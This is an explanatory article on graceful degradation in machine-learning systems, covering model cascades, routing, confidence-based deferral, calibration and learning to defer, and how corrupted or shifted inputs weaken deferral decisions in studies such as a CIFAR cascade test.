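# Graceful degradation in AI systems: deferring to larger models, simpler models or coarser answers

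## Graceful degradation and the parts of a model cascade

Graceful degradation is a gradual, limited loss of performance under bad conditions, instead of sudden failure. Engineers distinguish it from fault tolerance and brittleness. A fault-tolerant system shows its users no loss, as when the grid fails and a backup generator delivers the same voltage to every socket. A brittle system works normally up to some limit and then collapses. A building that degrades gracefully has dimmer lights and slower lifts during a power cut, but people can still use it.

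Problems in AI systems are often harder to notice than a power cut. An image classifier given a blurred photograph still returns a label in the usual format, but the label is wrong more often. The blur is a disturbance, which here means anything that moves a system away from the conditions its engineers built and tested it for. One way to limit the damage is to switch to a larger model, a simpler model, or a less specific answer.

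An early formal treatment comes from distributed computing, where some part of a network of machines is often broken. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, gave a program a ranked family of specifications. The program meets its preferred specification while the strongest set of constraints holds. When the environment allows only a weaker set, the program may also behave in ways they called "undesired but tolerated". For instance, a queue that should hand out its oldest item might instead hand out the oldest item that no other process has locked. Their cases included site crashes, timing errors and security breaches. Under this scheme, the designer must write down beforehand which worse behaviour is acceptable, and when.

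Fault tolerance does not remove that burden, because it relies on an assumption about how many parts fail at once. That assumption is sometimes wrong, and Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) proposed graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance for those cases in *Graceful degradation via versions*.

*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) applies the term to machine learning, where it means losing as little performance as possible as the data move further from the training distribution. Dymond criticises neural networks mainly for making errors on unfamiliar data with high confidence, so that nothing flags the errors. The survey divides the remedies into passive ones, where the system uses only what it already has, and active ones, where engineers update or retrain the model. Switching between already trained models is mostly a passive remedy. Dymond's definition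 is narrower than the older one, which also covers cases such as an overloaded data centre that has to degrade even though its inputs are ordinary.

### Kinds of disturbance

Natural corruption, such as rain, fog, blur, bad light or compression, is the most familiar kind. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight video models on the same questions about clean clips and about copies with one of twelve simulated corruptions. Every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy.

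Averages like these can hide sharp drops in accuracy. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a plant-disease classifier that gets 99.57% of clean test images right. Under JPEG compression, its accuracy stays above 95% through four of five severity levels, then drops to 67.81% at the fifth. Added brightness lowers accuracy to 90.21% at the mildest level and 23.85% at the most severe. The network thus degrades fairly gracefully under JPEG compression but is close to brittle under added brightness, so calling a model "robust" makes little sense without naming the disturbance.

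Data can be unfamiliar to a model without looking damaged. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), the models MedGemma and Gemma-3 labeled images of bowel tissue and were 5.4 and 4.5 points less accurate, respectively, on a collection from an external cohort than on the first collection.

A deliberate attack is worse, since the attacker has searched for the most harmful change. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), a standard traffic-sign classifier scored 96.0% on clean signs and 50.4% on signs carrying printed patches that had been optimised against a different network.

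When an input is lost, a brittle system can fail completely, while a graceful one keeps working with the inputs that remain. Many driving systems merge camera images with data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, into one map of the surroundings seen from above. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) cut off the LiDAR in one such detector. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 66.9 to 0.0. The cameras still worked, but the empty LiDAR features had spoiled the merged map. Zhang and colleagues then added a camera pathway that does not depend on the LiDAR, trained it first, and dropped one sensor or the other in half of the later training samples. The modified detector scored 68.3 with both sensors and 32.8 without the LiDAR, about the same as the 32.6 scored by a camera-only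 detector.

Outages and overload affect a system's capacity to process an input, rather than the input itself. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller that Microsoft's search engine Bing uses to handle overload. As load rises, the controller moves the whole product through a short sequence of states that engineers have tested beforehand, which examine fewer documents or turn off optional features. In January 2026 it managed nine traffic surges. The worst, at 2.38 times the usual peak, lowered Bing's relevance score by 0.425 points. In an earlier incident, when each service handled overload without coordinating with the others, a spike of under ten minutes lowered the score by 1.11 points and left results unstable for more than four hours.

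### What a system can switch to

Deferral passes an input from the model that normally handles it to a larger model or other expert. Giving a model longer to reason about the input serves the same purpose. Deferral suits inputs that are hard but still contain the information needed to answer. Fallback switches to a simpler or less capable model that the disturbance affects less, as with the camera pathway above. A coarser answer leaves out detail to stay correct, such as "dog" instead of "beagle".

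These fallbacks suit different problems. A larger model cannot recover the distances lost when a laser scanner stops sending data, and using one on an overloaded system worsens the shortage of computing capacity. A simpler model is a poor choice when the input is intact but the question is difficult.

The system can also abstain, giving no answer, or hand the input to a person. A handoff can be a close alternative to a coarser answer, as in Dymond's example of a drone surveying a disaster area. If the scene is unlike the drone's training images, the drone could warn its operator and recommend that people catalogue the area by hand, or it could report that the land is flooded without naming the type of land under the water. That report is less detailed than the operator wanted, but it still helps decide where to send boats.

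When a moving machine abstains, it has to take some physical action, such as stopping. The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has three modes. It enters a degraded mode if it loses one dedicated velocity sensor, and it makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed signal or both sources of absolute position.

### The working parts

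*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) separates two easily confused problems, deciding when to stop trusting a model and deciding what to predict instead. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would solve only the first. Most switching systems use separate parts to handle the two problems.

The first model handles every input by default. A deferral signal is a number meant to track whether the first model's answer is good. This is often the model's own confidence, but the racing car uses a set of on-off flags for sensors, and Bing uses a measure of load. A rule turns the signal into a decision, most simply by comparing it with a threshold. The second model takes the inputs that the rule passes on.

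The last part, the return to normal, matters when the switch affects a whole system over time rather than a single input. Bing's controller lowers quality as soon as load requires it and slows the return by an amount that operators can set. Slow recovery keeps quality low for longer than necessary. Fast recovery risks flapping, which is repeated switching between degraded and normal states. During one maintenance period, a Bing data centre with too little capacity for one compute-heavy model flapped for hours until staff added capacity. Risvik and colleagues accept this risk because staying in a degraded state too long costs Bing more revenue than trying again to recover.

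A cascade is two or more models in a fixed order, with a rule after each one to accept its answer or go on to the next. A router picks the model before any model has answered. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) defines both formally for T models. A router is a single function from the input to a number from 1 to T. A cascade is a series of yes-or-no functions, one per stage, each of which takes the input and everything gathered up to that stage. The last function always returns "stop" because there is no later model to defer to.

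A cascade uses extra computation to see a model's answer before deciding whether to try another model. According to *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), routing works well when answer quality can be estimated accurately in advance, and cascading works well when the estimate is accurate only once an answer exists. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a one-step router cannot revise its choice after seeing a bad answer, while a conventional cascade can, but only by going to the next model in line, even if another would suit the question better. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note that production systems often combine routing and cascading. Their survey, like most work on language models, assumes that a cascade runs from small to large because its purpose there is to save money. Bing instead serves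 everyone with the more compute-intensive model in normal conditions and uses lighter processing only under overload.

### Confidence and calibration

In most classifiers the confidence comes from a formula called softmax. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, y₁ to y_N, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(y_i) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(y_N))

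A network with three classes might give raw scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The network therefore answers "cat" with 67% confidence.

The formula has no option for "none of these", so when the same network is shown a bicycle, it still divides the full 100% among the three animals. If one animal's raw score is far above the others, that animal can get 99%. The formula doesn't guarantee that this percentage is a reliable probability of being right.

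Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model with 90% confidence on every image and 70% accuracy would have an error of 0.20.

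Calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee calibration under a disturbance. For one network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, Ziomek and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.063 on clean images and 0.288 at the heaviest level of corruption. This is a serious problem for a cascade, whose rule may keep accepting answers that are no longer reliable enough. Corruption does not always worsen calibration, however. On the larger ImageNet collection, the error of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, fell from 0.058 on clean images to 0.028 on corrupted ones.

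Miscalibration is also the standard complaint in the field. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that choose which components to run. Miscalibration was reported as a failure most often in work on sending queries to different language models, at 75%.

Even good calibration would not be enough, because the signal has to separate good answers from bad ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but a rule cannot use that confidence to decide which inputs to defer. Something similar happened in the bowel-tissue study. The standard correction, which divides the scores by a fitted constant, pushed the confidence to within 0.02 of 0.5 for every image, so a threshold could do little to separate good answers from bad ones.

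### Accuracy and cost

Two identities describe how a two-model cascade performs. The deferral rate r is the share of inputs that the deferral rule passes to the second model.

Accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy on kept inputs + r × accuracy on deferred inputs

Cost per input = cost of first model + r × cost of second model

Suppose a small model receives 1,000 clean images. It answers 700 of them, getting 92% right, and passes the other 300 to a large model, which gets 80% right. Together they answer 644 + 240 = 884 images correctly, or 88.4%. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per image and the large one uses 10, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per image, compared with 10 for sending every image to the large model.

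The gain from deferral depends on how accurate the small model would have been on the 300 images it deferred, which that list omits. If it had got half of them right, it would have scored 79.4% alone, and deferral would have added nine points. At 80%, deferral would have used an extra 3 units per image without improving accuracy. The gain is r times the difference between the two models' accuracy on the deferred inputs. A large model with excellent overall accuracy can still do worse than expected on these inputs because the rule selects hard cases.

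The cost identity includes the cost of both models for every deferred input, because a cascade runs both. A router with the same split would run only one model per input, costing 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units plus the cost of the router itself. A cascade can also cost more than the large model alone, which happens at these prices once r passes 90%.

A fallback saves nothing if the larger model runs first and a smaller one then replaces some of its answers, because the system has already used 10 units before it switches. A fallback meant to relieve overload therefore has to take effect before the heavy computation starts, as Bing's does.

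When switches between models are independent of the input, one can use the accuracy identity to predict performance. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a traffic controller that uses a language model and reverts to a simpler configuration when the language model fails. Its expected performance is (1 − p) times that of the full system plus p times that of the fallback, where p is the probability of failure. Because the simulated failures are random, one can measure each configuration on ordinary traffic and combine the results. In a cascade, the kept and deferred inputs differ by design, so the two models' overall test scores are not enough to calculate the cascade's accuracy.

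The terms also change under a disturbance. If the small model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, more inputs go to the large model and the cost rises. At r = 0.6, the invented cascade costs 7 units per image instead of 4. If the small model's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls, r and the cost stay the same as on clean data, but accuracy drops on the inputs it keeps. Operators cannot measure that drop until someone supplies the right answers.

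## How a cascade decides to defer, and how corrupted inputs mislead it

After the first model answers, a cascade compares the deferral signal with a threshold to decide whether to accept the answer or run the next model. With a threshold of 70%, it accepts the label "cat" for a photograph if the first model is 75% confident, but runs the next model if the first is only 65% confident.

Engineers usually choose the threshold on clean data with known answers, where they can count mistakes. The threshold then stays the same when fog or a dirty lens changes the first model's accuracy, its confidence and the second model's accuracy, usually by different amounts. Even without damaged inputs, a threshold that works in one workload often fails in another, and practitioners retune it by hand for each deployment, according to *UCCI* (2026), a paper on language model cascades.

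### Deferral signals

For a classifier, the usual signal is the softmax probability of the top class. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the classes, is a common alternative.

A language model produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system has to combine many numbers into one. Perplexity does this by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities and taking the exponential of the average. A four-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.92, against 1.11 if all four were 0.9. If the answer had forty tokens, with one at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9, its perplexity would be only 1.17. A long answer can therefore have low perplexity even if one word is very uncertain, and that may be the word that matters. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses a similar measure, the average over tokens of one minus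 the probability, which has the same weakness.

A system can measure agreement between sampled answers without access to the model's probabilities. It asks the first model the same question several times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) lists this among the established signals, together with the confidence a model states in words and the margin between the two likeliest first tokens. In the earlier example with a 30% deferral rate, taking five samples would raise the compute used from 4 to 8 units per input. Agreement also fails as a signal when the model makes the same mistake every time.

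Two other signals come from outside the first model. A separate scoring model, a small network trained on labelled examples, predicts whether deferring will help. A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an input lies from the training data. This distance is an unreliable guide to whether the answer is right, since a model can get an unusual photograph of a dog right and an ordinary one wrong.

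Most of these numbers are not probabilities of being right, so engineers have to convert them to weigh accuracy against price. *UCCI* does this for the token margin with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the signal to the observed error rate that can move in only one direction. The conversion cut the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. It doesn't reorder the inputs, so a wrong answer with a larger margin than a right one will not get a lower confidence. Calibration still seems to help in practice. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), cascades of language models were more accurate on every dataset after temperature scaling (dividing the raw scores by a fitted constant).

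### The ideal rule, and when confidence is enough

Suppose the first model has probability p₁ of being right about a given input, and the second model has probability p₂. The price c of calling the second model is in the same units as accuracy: c = 0.05 means that the operator will pay for up to 20 extra calls to gain one right answer. Keeping the first answer has an expected loss of 1 − p₁. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − p₂ plus the price. Deferring is better when

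1 − p₂ + c < 1 − p₁, which is the same as p₂ − p₁ > c.

Each decision affects only its own input, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for every input also minimizes the total expected loss. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved this for two fixed models. They also showed that a wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between p₂ − p₁ and c, so mistakes near the boundary add little.

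A plain confidence threshold uses only p₁. The three invented photographs below show what this leaves out, assuming that c = 0.05 and that the first model's confidence equals p₁ exactly.

| Photograph | p₁ | p₂ | p₂ − p₁ | Ideal rule | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | defer | defer |
| Almost black frame | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | keep | defer |
| Rare breed | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | defer | keep |

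The threshold gives the wrong decision for two of the three inputs, even though the confidence estimates are perfect. For the black frame, "keep" means only that consulting another model is not worthwhile. A system that can abstain should do so on this input.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold achieves the same accuracy as the ideal rule at every deferral rate if sorting the inputs by p₁ gives the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is a second model that is equally likely to be right on every input. If that probability is 95% and c is 0.05, the ideal rule is to defer whenever p₁ is below 0.90.

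They then built cascades that break the condition. In one, a small network trained on all the ImageNet classes deferred to a larger network trained on every dog picture but only 4% or 2% of the other pictures. Confidence-based deferral kept sending the larger network pictures of other things, which it classified poorly. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did much better, but it has to run both models on every input, so it saves no computation. A practical substitute was a scoring network that uses only the first model's probabilities to predict the gain from deferring. It beat plain confidence at low deferral rates. When the second network was trained on all the pictures, confidence did about as well as the other methods.

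The scorer also did better when the researchers randomised the training labels of 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's classes. Both models are then close to guessing on those classes, so a confidence rule wastes calls on them. Heavy input corruption can have a similar effect by lowering p₁ and p₂ together until the difference between them is too small to justify deferring, even when confidence is low.

Scoring networks can overfit. When the second model's training set included 8% of the non-dog pictures, even a small scorer, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did well on its training data but poorly on the test set.

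### Learning to defer

The scorers above take both models as given. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The expert can be a person or another model. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary classes and apply softmax to all of them. If q stands for the resulting probabilities and y for the right class, the loss for one training example is

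L = −log q(y) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

On an example that the expert gets wrong, the second term vanishes and the classifier learns the class in the usual way. When the expert is right, the two terms compete. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the competition settles at

q(class i) = P(class i) / (1 + e) and q(defer) = e / (1 + e),

where e is the expert's chance of being right on that input. If the likeliest class has probability 0.6 and the expert is right with probability 0.8, the two outputs are 0.33 and 0.44, and the system defers. This is the ideal rule with a price of zero.

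Joint training matters most when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is limited to a straight-line boundary. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates the classes in neither. With joint training, the system can defer the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier's line to the smaller group.

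The system now learns its deferral rule from particular data, so the rule may work less well if the data change. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that set a threshold on an estimate of uncertainty. The task was to find glaucoma in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. The study measured accuracy on the photographs that the system kept, which should rise as the system defers more.

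The learned methods already struggled on clean photographs. One mostly deferred patients with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On noisy photographs, the same method lowered accuracy on the kept images at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it got wrong. The best method was SWAG, which estimates uncertainty by sampling many slightly different sets of weights for one network and measuring how much their answers vary. Monte Carlo dropout also estimates uncertainty, by switching off random parts of the network and comparing the repeated outputs, but it did worst of the five methods and made deferral worse even on clean images.

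Jitkrittum and colleagues did find that learned scorers improved deferral under distribution shift, but the shift they tested was in class frequency, not image quality. Some classes had 500 training images and others 50, while the test set contained all classes equally, and the larger network did better on the rare classes. A scorer can learn that pattern from clean images, but it can't learn from them how sensor noise will change the model outputs it takes as input.

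Wundram and Baumgartner also had to train ten models per learned method to cover the range of deferral rates, and small changes to the cost setting caused large jumps in the rate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) avoids this retraining. For each of two fixed models, it defines an "ideal distribution", a reweighted version of the data that favours the inputs on which that model does well. A scorer estimates the ratio between the two distributions, and the system defers when an input fits the second model's distribution better than the first's by more than a set threshold. The operator only has to move this threshold to change the deferral rate.

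### When the expert changes

All of these rules treat the expert's reliability as fixed, but it often changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In the paper's version of the ideal rule, the expert's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the input. The paper implements this rule either with a separate deferral output for each time step or with a recurrent network that also takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

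They tested both on image sequences with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, system accuracy was 90.38% with ordinary learned deferral, 93.83% with the separate outputs and 93.70% with the recurrent network. The gains were about two percentage points for the second annotator and one for the third. They were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

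Most of the improvement came from learning how each annotator's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding up to 0.58 points during a sudden drop in accuracy. The system gets the expert's answers only on the inputs it defers, so if it has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered.

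A fogged lens can lower a large model's p₂ as much as fatigue can lower an expert's. The analogy is imperfect because the fog also affects the first model, whereas Mou and colleagues keep the classification task constant and vary only the expert.

### Training the first model for deferral

Instead of learning a rule, engineers can train the first model so that its ordinary confidence becomes a better signal. Gatekeeper, a training loss from Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, does this in a second round of training:

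L = α × L_right + (1 − α) × L_wrong

L_right is the usual cross-entropy loss on the examples that the small model currently gets right, and it pushes the model's confidence on them up. L_wrong covers the examples the model gets wrong. It measures the distance between the model's output and an even spread over all classes, so in a ten-class problem, training pushes the output for these examples towards 10% for each class. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts.

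L_wrong trains the model to be unsure of its mistakes, but not to correct them. With a low α, the small model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model gets fewer right overall because it loses accuracy on hard inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found this trade-off in image classifiers, language models and vision-language models. Instructing a language model to express low confidence or answer "N" when uncertain brought no reliable improvement.

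Their measure of a good signal is the deferral-performance score. To compute it, one varies the threshold so that the deferral rate r runs from 0 to 1 and plots the cascade's accuracy at each rate. Deferring at random gives a straight line from the small model's accuracy a₁ to the large model's accuracy a₂. The "ideal" curve defers the small model's mistakes first:

accuracy = a₁ + r × (a₂ − a₁) / (1 − a₁), until r reaches 1 − a₁, and a₂ after that.

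The score is the area between the cascade's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the ideal curve and the random line. It is 1 when the cascade detects the small model's mistakes perfectly and 0 when it defers at random.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the ideal curve as an upper bound, which is not quite right, because the curve ignores p₂. With a₁ = 75.2% and a₂ = 94.1%, the curve reaches its maximum at a deferral rate of 24.8%. If the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes, as they assume, a rule that deferred only the inputs where the small model is wrong and the large one is right would reach the same maximum at a deferral rate of 18.9%.

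The denominator is a₁ × (a₂ − a₁) / 2, so it approaches zero as the two accuracies converge. The score therefore means very little when the two models are equally bad.

### What corruption does to confidence

Gatekeeper's loss shapes confidence on the training data but does not control it on damaged images, where ordinary networks can be overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite pictures or everyday photographs, with a simple classifier on top of each. Simulated cloud cut their average accuracy from 84% to 34% at the third of five severity levels and to 15% at the fifth. Confidence fell much less, so nearly every model became overconfident, especially under the corruptions that reduced accuracy most.

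One of their tests resembles a cascade's decision to defer. It sets aside the 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence and measures accuracy on the rest, which should rise. The gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models. In those cases, a cascade would defer inputs that the model gets right at least as often as the ones it keeps.

The usual fixes didn't help much. Under cloud, the satellite-trained encoders had a calibration error of 0.403 with temperature scaling fitted on clean images and 0.400 without it. Ensembles helped somewhat at medium severity, but they made calibration worse for one encoder at the highest level. A Gaussian process, a type of probabilistic classifier, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Picking the encoder with the best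 calibration on clean images wouldn't have reliably helped either. The rank correlation between calibration on clean images and calibration at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the classifier's confidence stays high because the features it receives barely change. Under corruption, the satellite-trained encoders' internal features changed less than those of encoders trained on everyday photographs, yet their accuracy fell by about as much. Stable features can't be the whole explanation, because one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, also had them but was the least overconfident of all.

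*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested classifiers on clean pictures of unfamiliar subtypes, such as a ship shown to a classifier that had learned "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes. On the largest test, a 50-layer network was 91.0% accurate on familiar subtypes and 60.7% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. When the researchers corrupted the familiar pictures until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence dropped by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 points on the new subtypes. A confidence rule is therefore more likely to catch a blurred picture than a sharp picture of something new, although even under blur, confidence fell much less than accuracy.

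Su and colleagues also tested whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch the new subtypes. At a setting that falsely flagged 5% of familiar pictures, a detector using top-class probability caught 12–16% of the new subtypes on three of the benchmarks and 6% on the fourth. Another detector measured the distance to the nearest class in the network's internal features and did slightly worse than chance. Networks that learn only broad categories tend to merge their subtypes, so they represent a ship much like any other vehicle. Starting from a network pretrained on a finer set of labels raised that detector's score from 0.45 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, though the classifier remained overconfident.

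Corrupted inputs can also make a cascade defer more often. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026), in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, built a cascade for insurance claims by maize farmers in Kenya. A small model estimates the probability that a photograph shows damage, and photographs that score above a threshold go to a second model for diagnosis. At a threshold of 0.5, the cascade caught 97.4% of damaged crops but sent 87% of the photographs to the second model. Noise, colour shifts and blur made the small model pass on more photographs, while the second model's diagnoses stayed stable.

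That stability arose because, as Hagbe and colleagues state, the second model in the experiment always received the clean version of the photograph. A real system has this protection only if it can get a better image, for instance by asking the farmer for another photograph. Otherwise, both models read the same blurred file.

### A cascade tested on damaged images

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) gave the same damaged images to both models in a cascade. They used a small convolutional network as the first model and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, as the second. They trained both on clean images from CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the small one with Gatekeeper at five values of α. The confidence threshold was always 0.7.

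The damaged images came in two forms. Static corruptions add noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts such as compression at one of five severity levels, with 10,000 test images for each type at each level. Sequential perturbations are series of 30 frames in which the damage develops gradually.

The best cascade on clean images used α = 0.9. The table gives its accuracy and its carbon emissions, which the researchers estimated with the software tool CodeCarbon. The last row applies the cost identity to their figures, using their deferral rates on clean images of 0.505 and 0.787.

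| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 emissions | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 75.2% | 0.029 | 35.7% | 0.042 |
| Cascade, reported | 92.2% | 0.029 | 74.4% | 0.029 |
| Large model alone | 94.1% | 0.0476 | 77.1% | 0.295 |
| Cascade, by the cost identity | – | 0.053 | – | 0.274 |

The accuracies are plausible, since each cascade falls between random deferral and the ideal curve at its deferral rate, but the emissions are implausible. On CIFAR-10 the cascade should emit slightly more than the large model alone, and on CIFAR-100 it should save about 7%, whereas Mitra and colleagues report a tenfold saving. The reported CIFAR-100 cascade emits less than the small model alone, although every image passes through the small model first. The large model's emissions are six times higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, for images of the same size and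 almost the same network. Measurement overhead may have hidden the differences between models, but whatever the cause, the tenfold figure is not reliable evidence that cascades save energy.

A good deferral-performance score also doesn't guarantee an accurate cascade, because the score averages over all thresholds and the cascade uses only one. On clean inputs, the CIFAR-10 cascade at α = 0.1 had the highest score of the five, 0.861, but the lowest accuracy, 58.4%.

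**Unreliable confidence.** Mitra and colleagues found three ways for the cascade to fail. In one, the small model's confidence no longer identified its mistakes well, so the cascade made poor use of a large model that was still accurate. Under the mildest noise on CIFAR-10, the large model was 84% accurate and the small one 67%, so deferring could still have helped a lot. But the deferral-performance score fell from 0.686 on clean images to about 0.35 under noise.

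The size of this loss is uncertain because the figures conflict. The paper gives the gap between 84% and 67% as 27 points, but it is 17. It also puts the cascade's accuracy under noise at about 38% to 58% across the severity levels, so even at the mildest level the cascade would score at most 58%, below the small model alone. Random deferral between these two models would give between 67% and 84%, and a score of 0.35 would give an average of about 78% over all deferral rates. To get 58%, the rule would have to do far worse than chance, keeping many images that only the large model gets right and deferring many that only the small model gets right.

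The paper also reports that the cascade loses about 19 points of recoverable accuracy, which matches neither the 17 points between the two models nor the 26 points between the large model and the cascade. The number may come from the gap between the models on clean inputs, which is 18.9 points. Or the 67% may belong to the small model before fine-tuning, which would make the cascade's low accuracy less strange.

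**Both models fail.** Under the most severe noise on CIFAR-100, both models fell below 10% accuracy, and the cascade's accuracy dropped from 74.4% on clean images to about 10%. Deferral can't help when neither model can classify the image correctly. The deferral-performance score doesn't help diagnose this failure, because its denominator is then close to zero.

**More stable answers but less deferral.** On the gradual sequences, the cascade's accuracy fell less, from 92.2% to 80–85% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 51–59% on CIFAR-100. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, which an operator could easily mistake for robustness. But the deferral rate dropped from 0.505 to 0.34–0.39 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.787 to 0.59–0.62 on CIFAR-100, so the cascade was accepting more of the small model's answers as the images got worse.

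By a rough calculation, the drop in deferral would account for 4 to 6 of the 7 to 12 accuracy points that the cascade lost, and the rest would come from the models making more mistakes. This assumes that each percentage point of deferral adds about a third of a point of accuracy, as it did on clean CIFAR-10 images, where deferring 50.5% of the inputs raised accuracy by 17 points. The reported fall in answer changes, up to 67% on CIFAR-10, is harder to interpret because the baseline is unclear and a series of identical clean frames would produce no changes at all.

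The directions of these results are more reliable than their sizes. The weakening of the confidence signal agrees with what Lehmann and colleagues found across 16 encoders, the collapse of both models on CIFAR-100 is clear without a precise comparison, and the drop in deferral rates comes from a direct count. The emissions, the 19-point loss and the cascade's exact accuracy under noise need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them. The study also covers only one pair of architectures on very small images, and its error bars show variation between types of damage, not between training runs.

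### Adapting the decision to the damage

Mitra and colleagues propose two remedies for future work. One is a threshold that adapts when inputs degrade, and the other is to correct the confidence for corruption before the system applies the rule. Neither has been tested yet, but the ideal rule gives some idea of where each could work.

An adaptive threshold is most promising for suppressed deferral, because raising the threshold sends more inputs to the large model again. The system could do this without labels by ranking recent inputs by confidence and always deferring the lowest half. But a fixed deferral rate also stops the system from deferring more when the images get harder.

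When the deferral signal is broken, moving the threshold changes how many inputs the system defers but not how well it chooses them. The crude solution is to send every input to the large model. On mildly noisy CIFAR-10 images, that would give 84% accuracy, higher than any figure Mitra and colleagues report for the cascade under noise. By the earlier figures, it would also use 11 units per input, or 10 if the system skips the small model, so only operators with spare capacity could do it.

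If both models have collapsed, extra deferral wastes money, and the system should abstain or try another kind of fallback. A controller that raises the threshold whenever it detects corruption would defer more even then, so the threshold should depend on how accurate each model is on the particular kind of damage. Engineers can measure this beforehand by running both models on labelled images with added noise, blur and fog, then store a threshold for each type and severity. The method depends on recognising the damage in use. Su and colleagues had this problem with unfamiliar subtypes. A temperature fitted on those subtypes closed most of the calibration gap, but using it requires identifying which inputs are new, and their detectors were poor at that. Visible noise is probably easier to recognise than a new subtype. An attacker who deliberately raises the first model's confidence is a harder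 case.

A cascade with statistical guarantees still needs to detect shifts in its inputs. *RouteNLP* sets its thresholds by conformal risk control, which picks a cut-off using a labelled sample of 500 examples per task and model. It aims to accept answers below the quality target on at most 5% of all inputs. The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the sample, so *RouteNLP* recommends using these thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in production.

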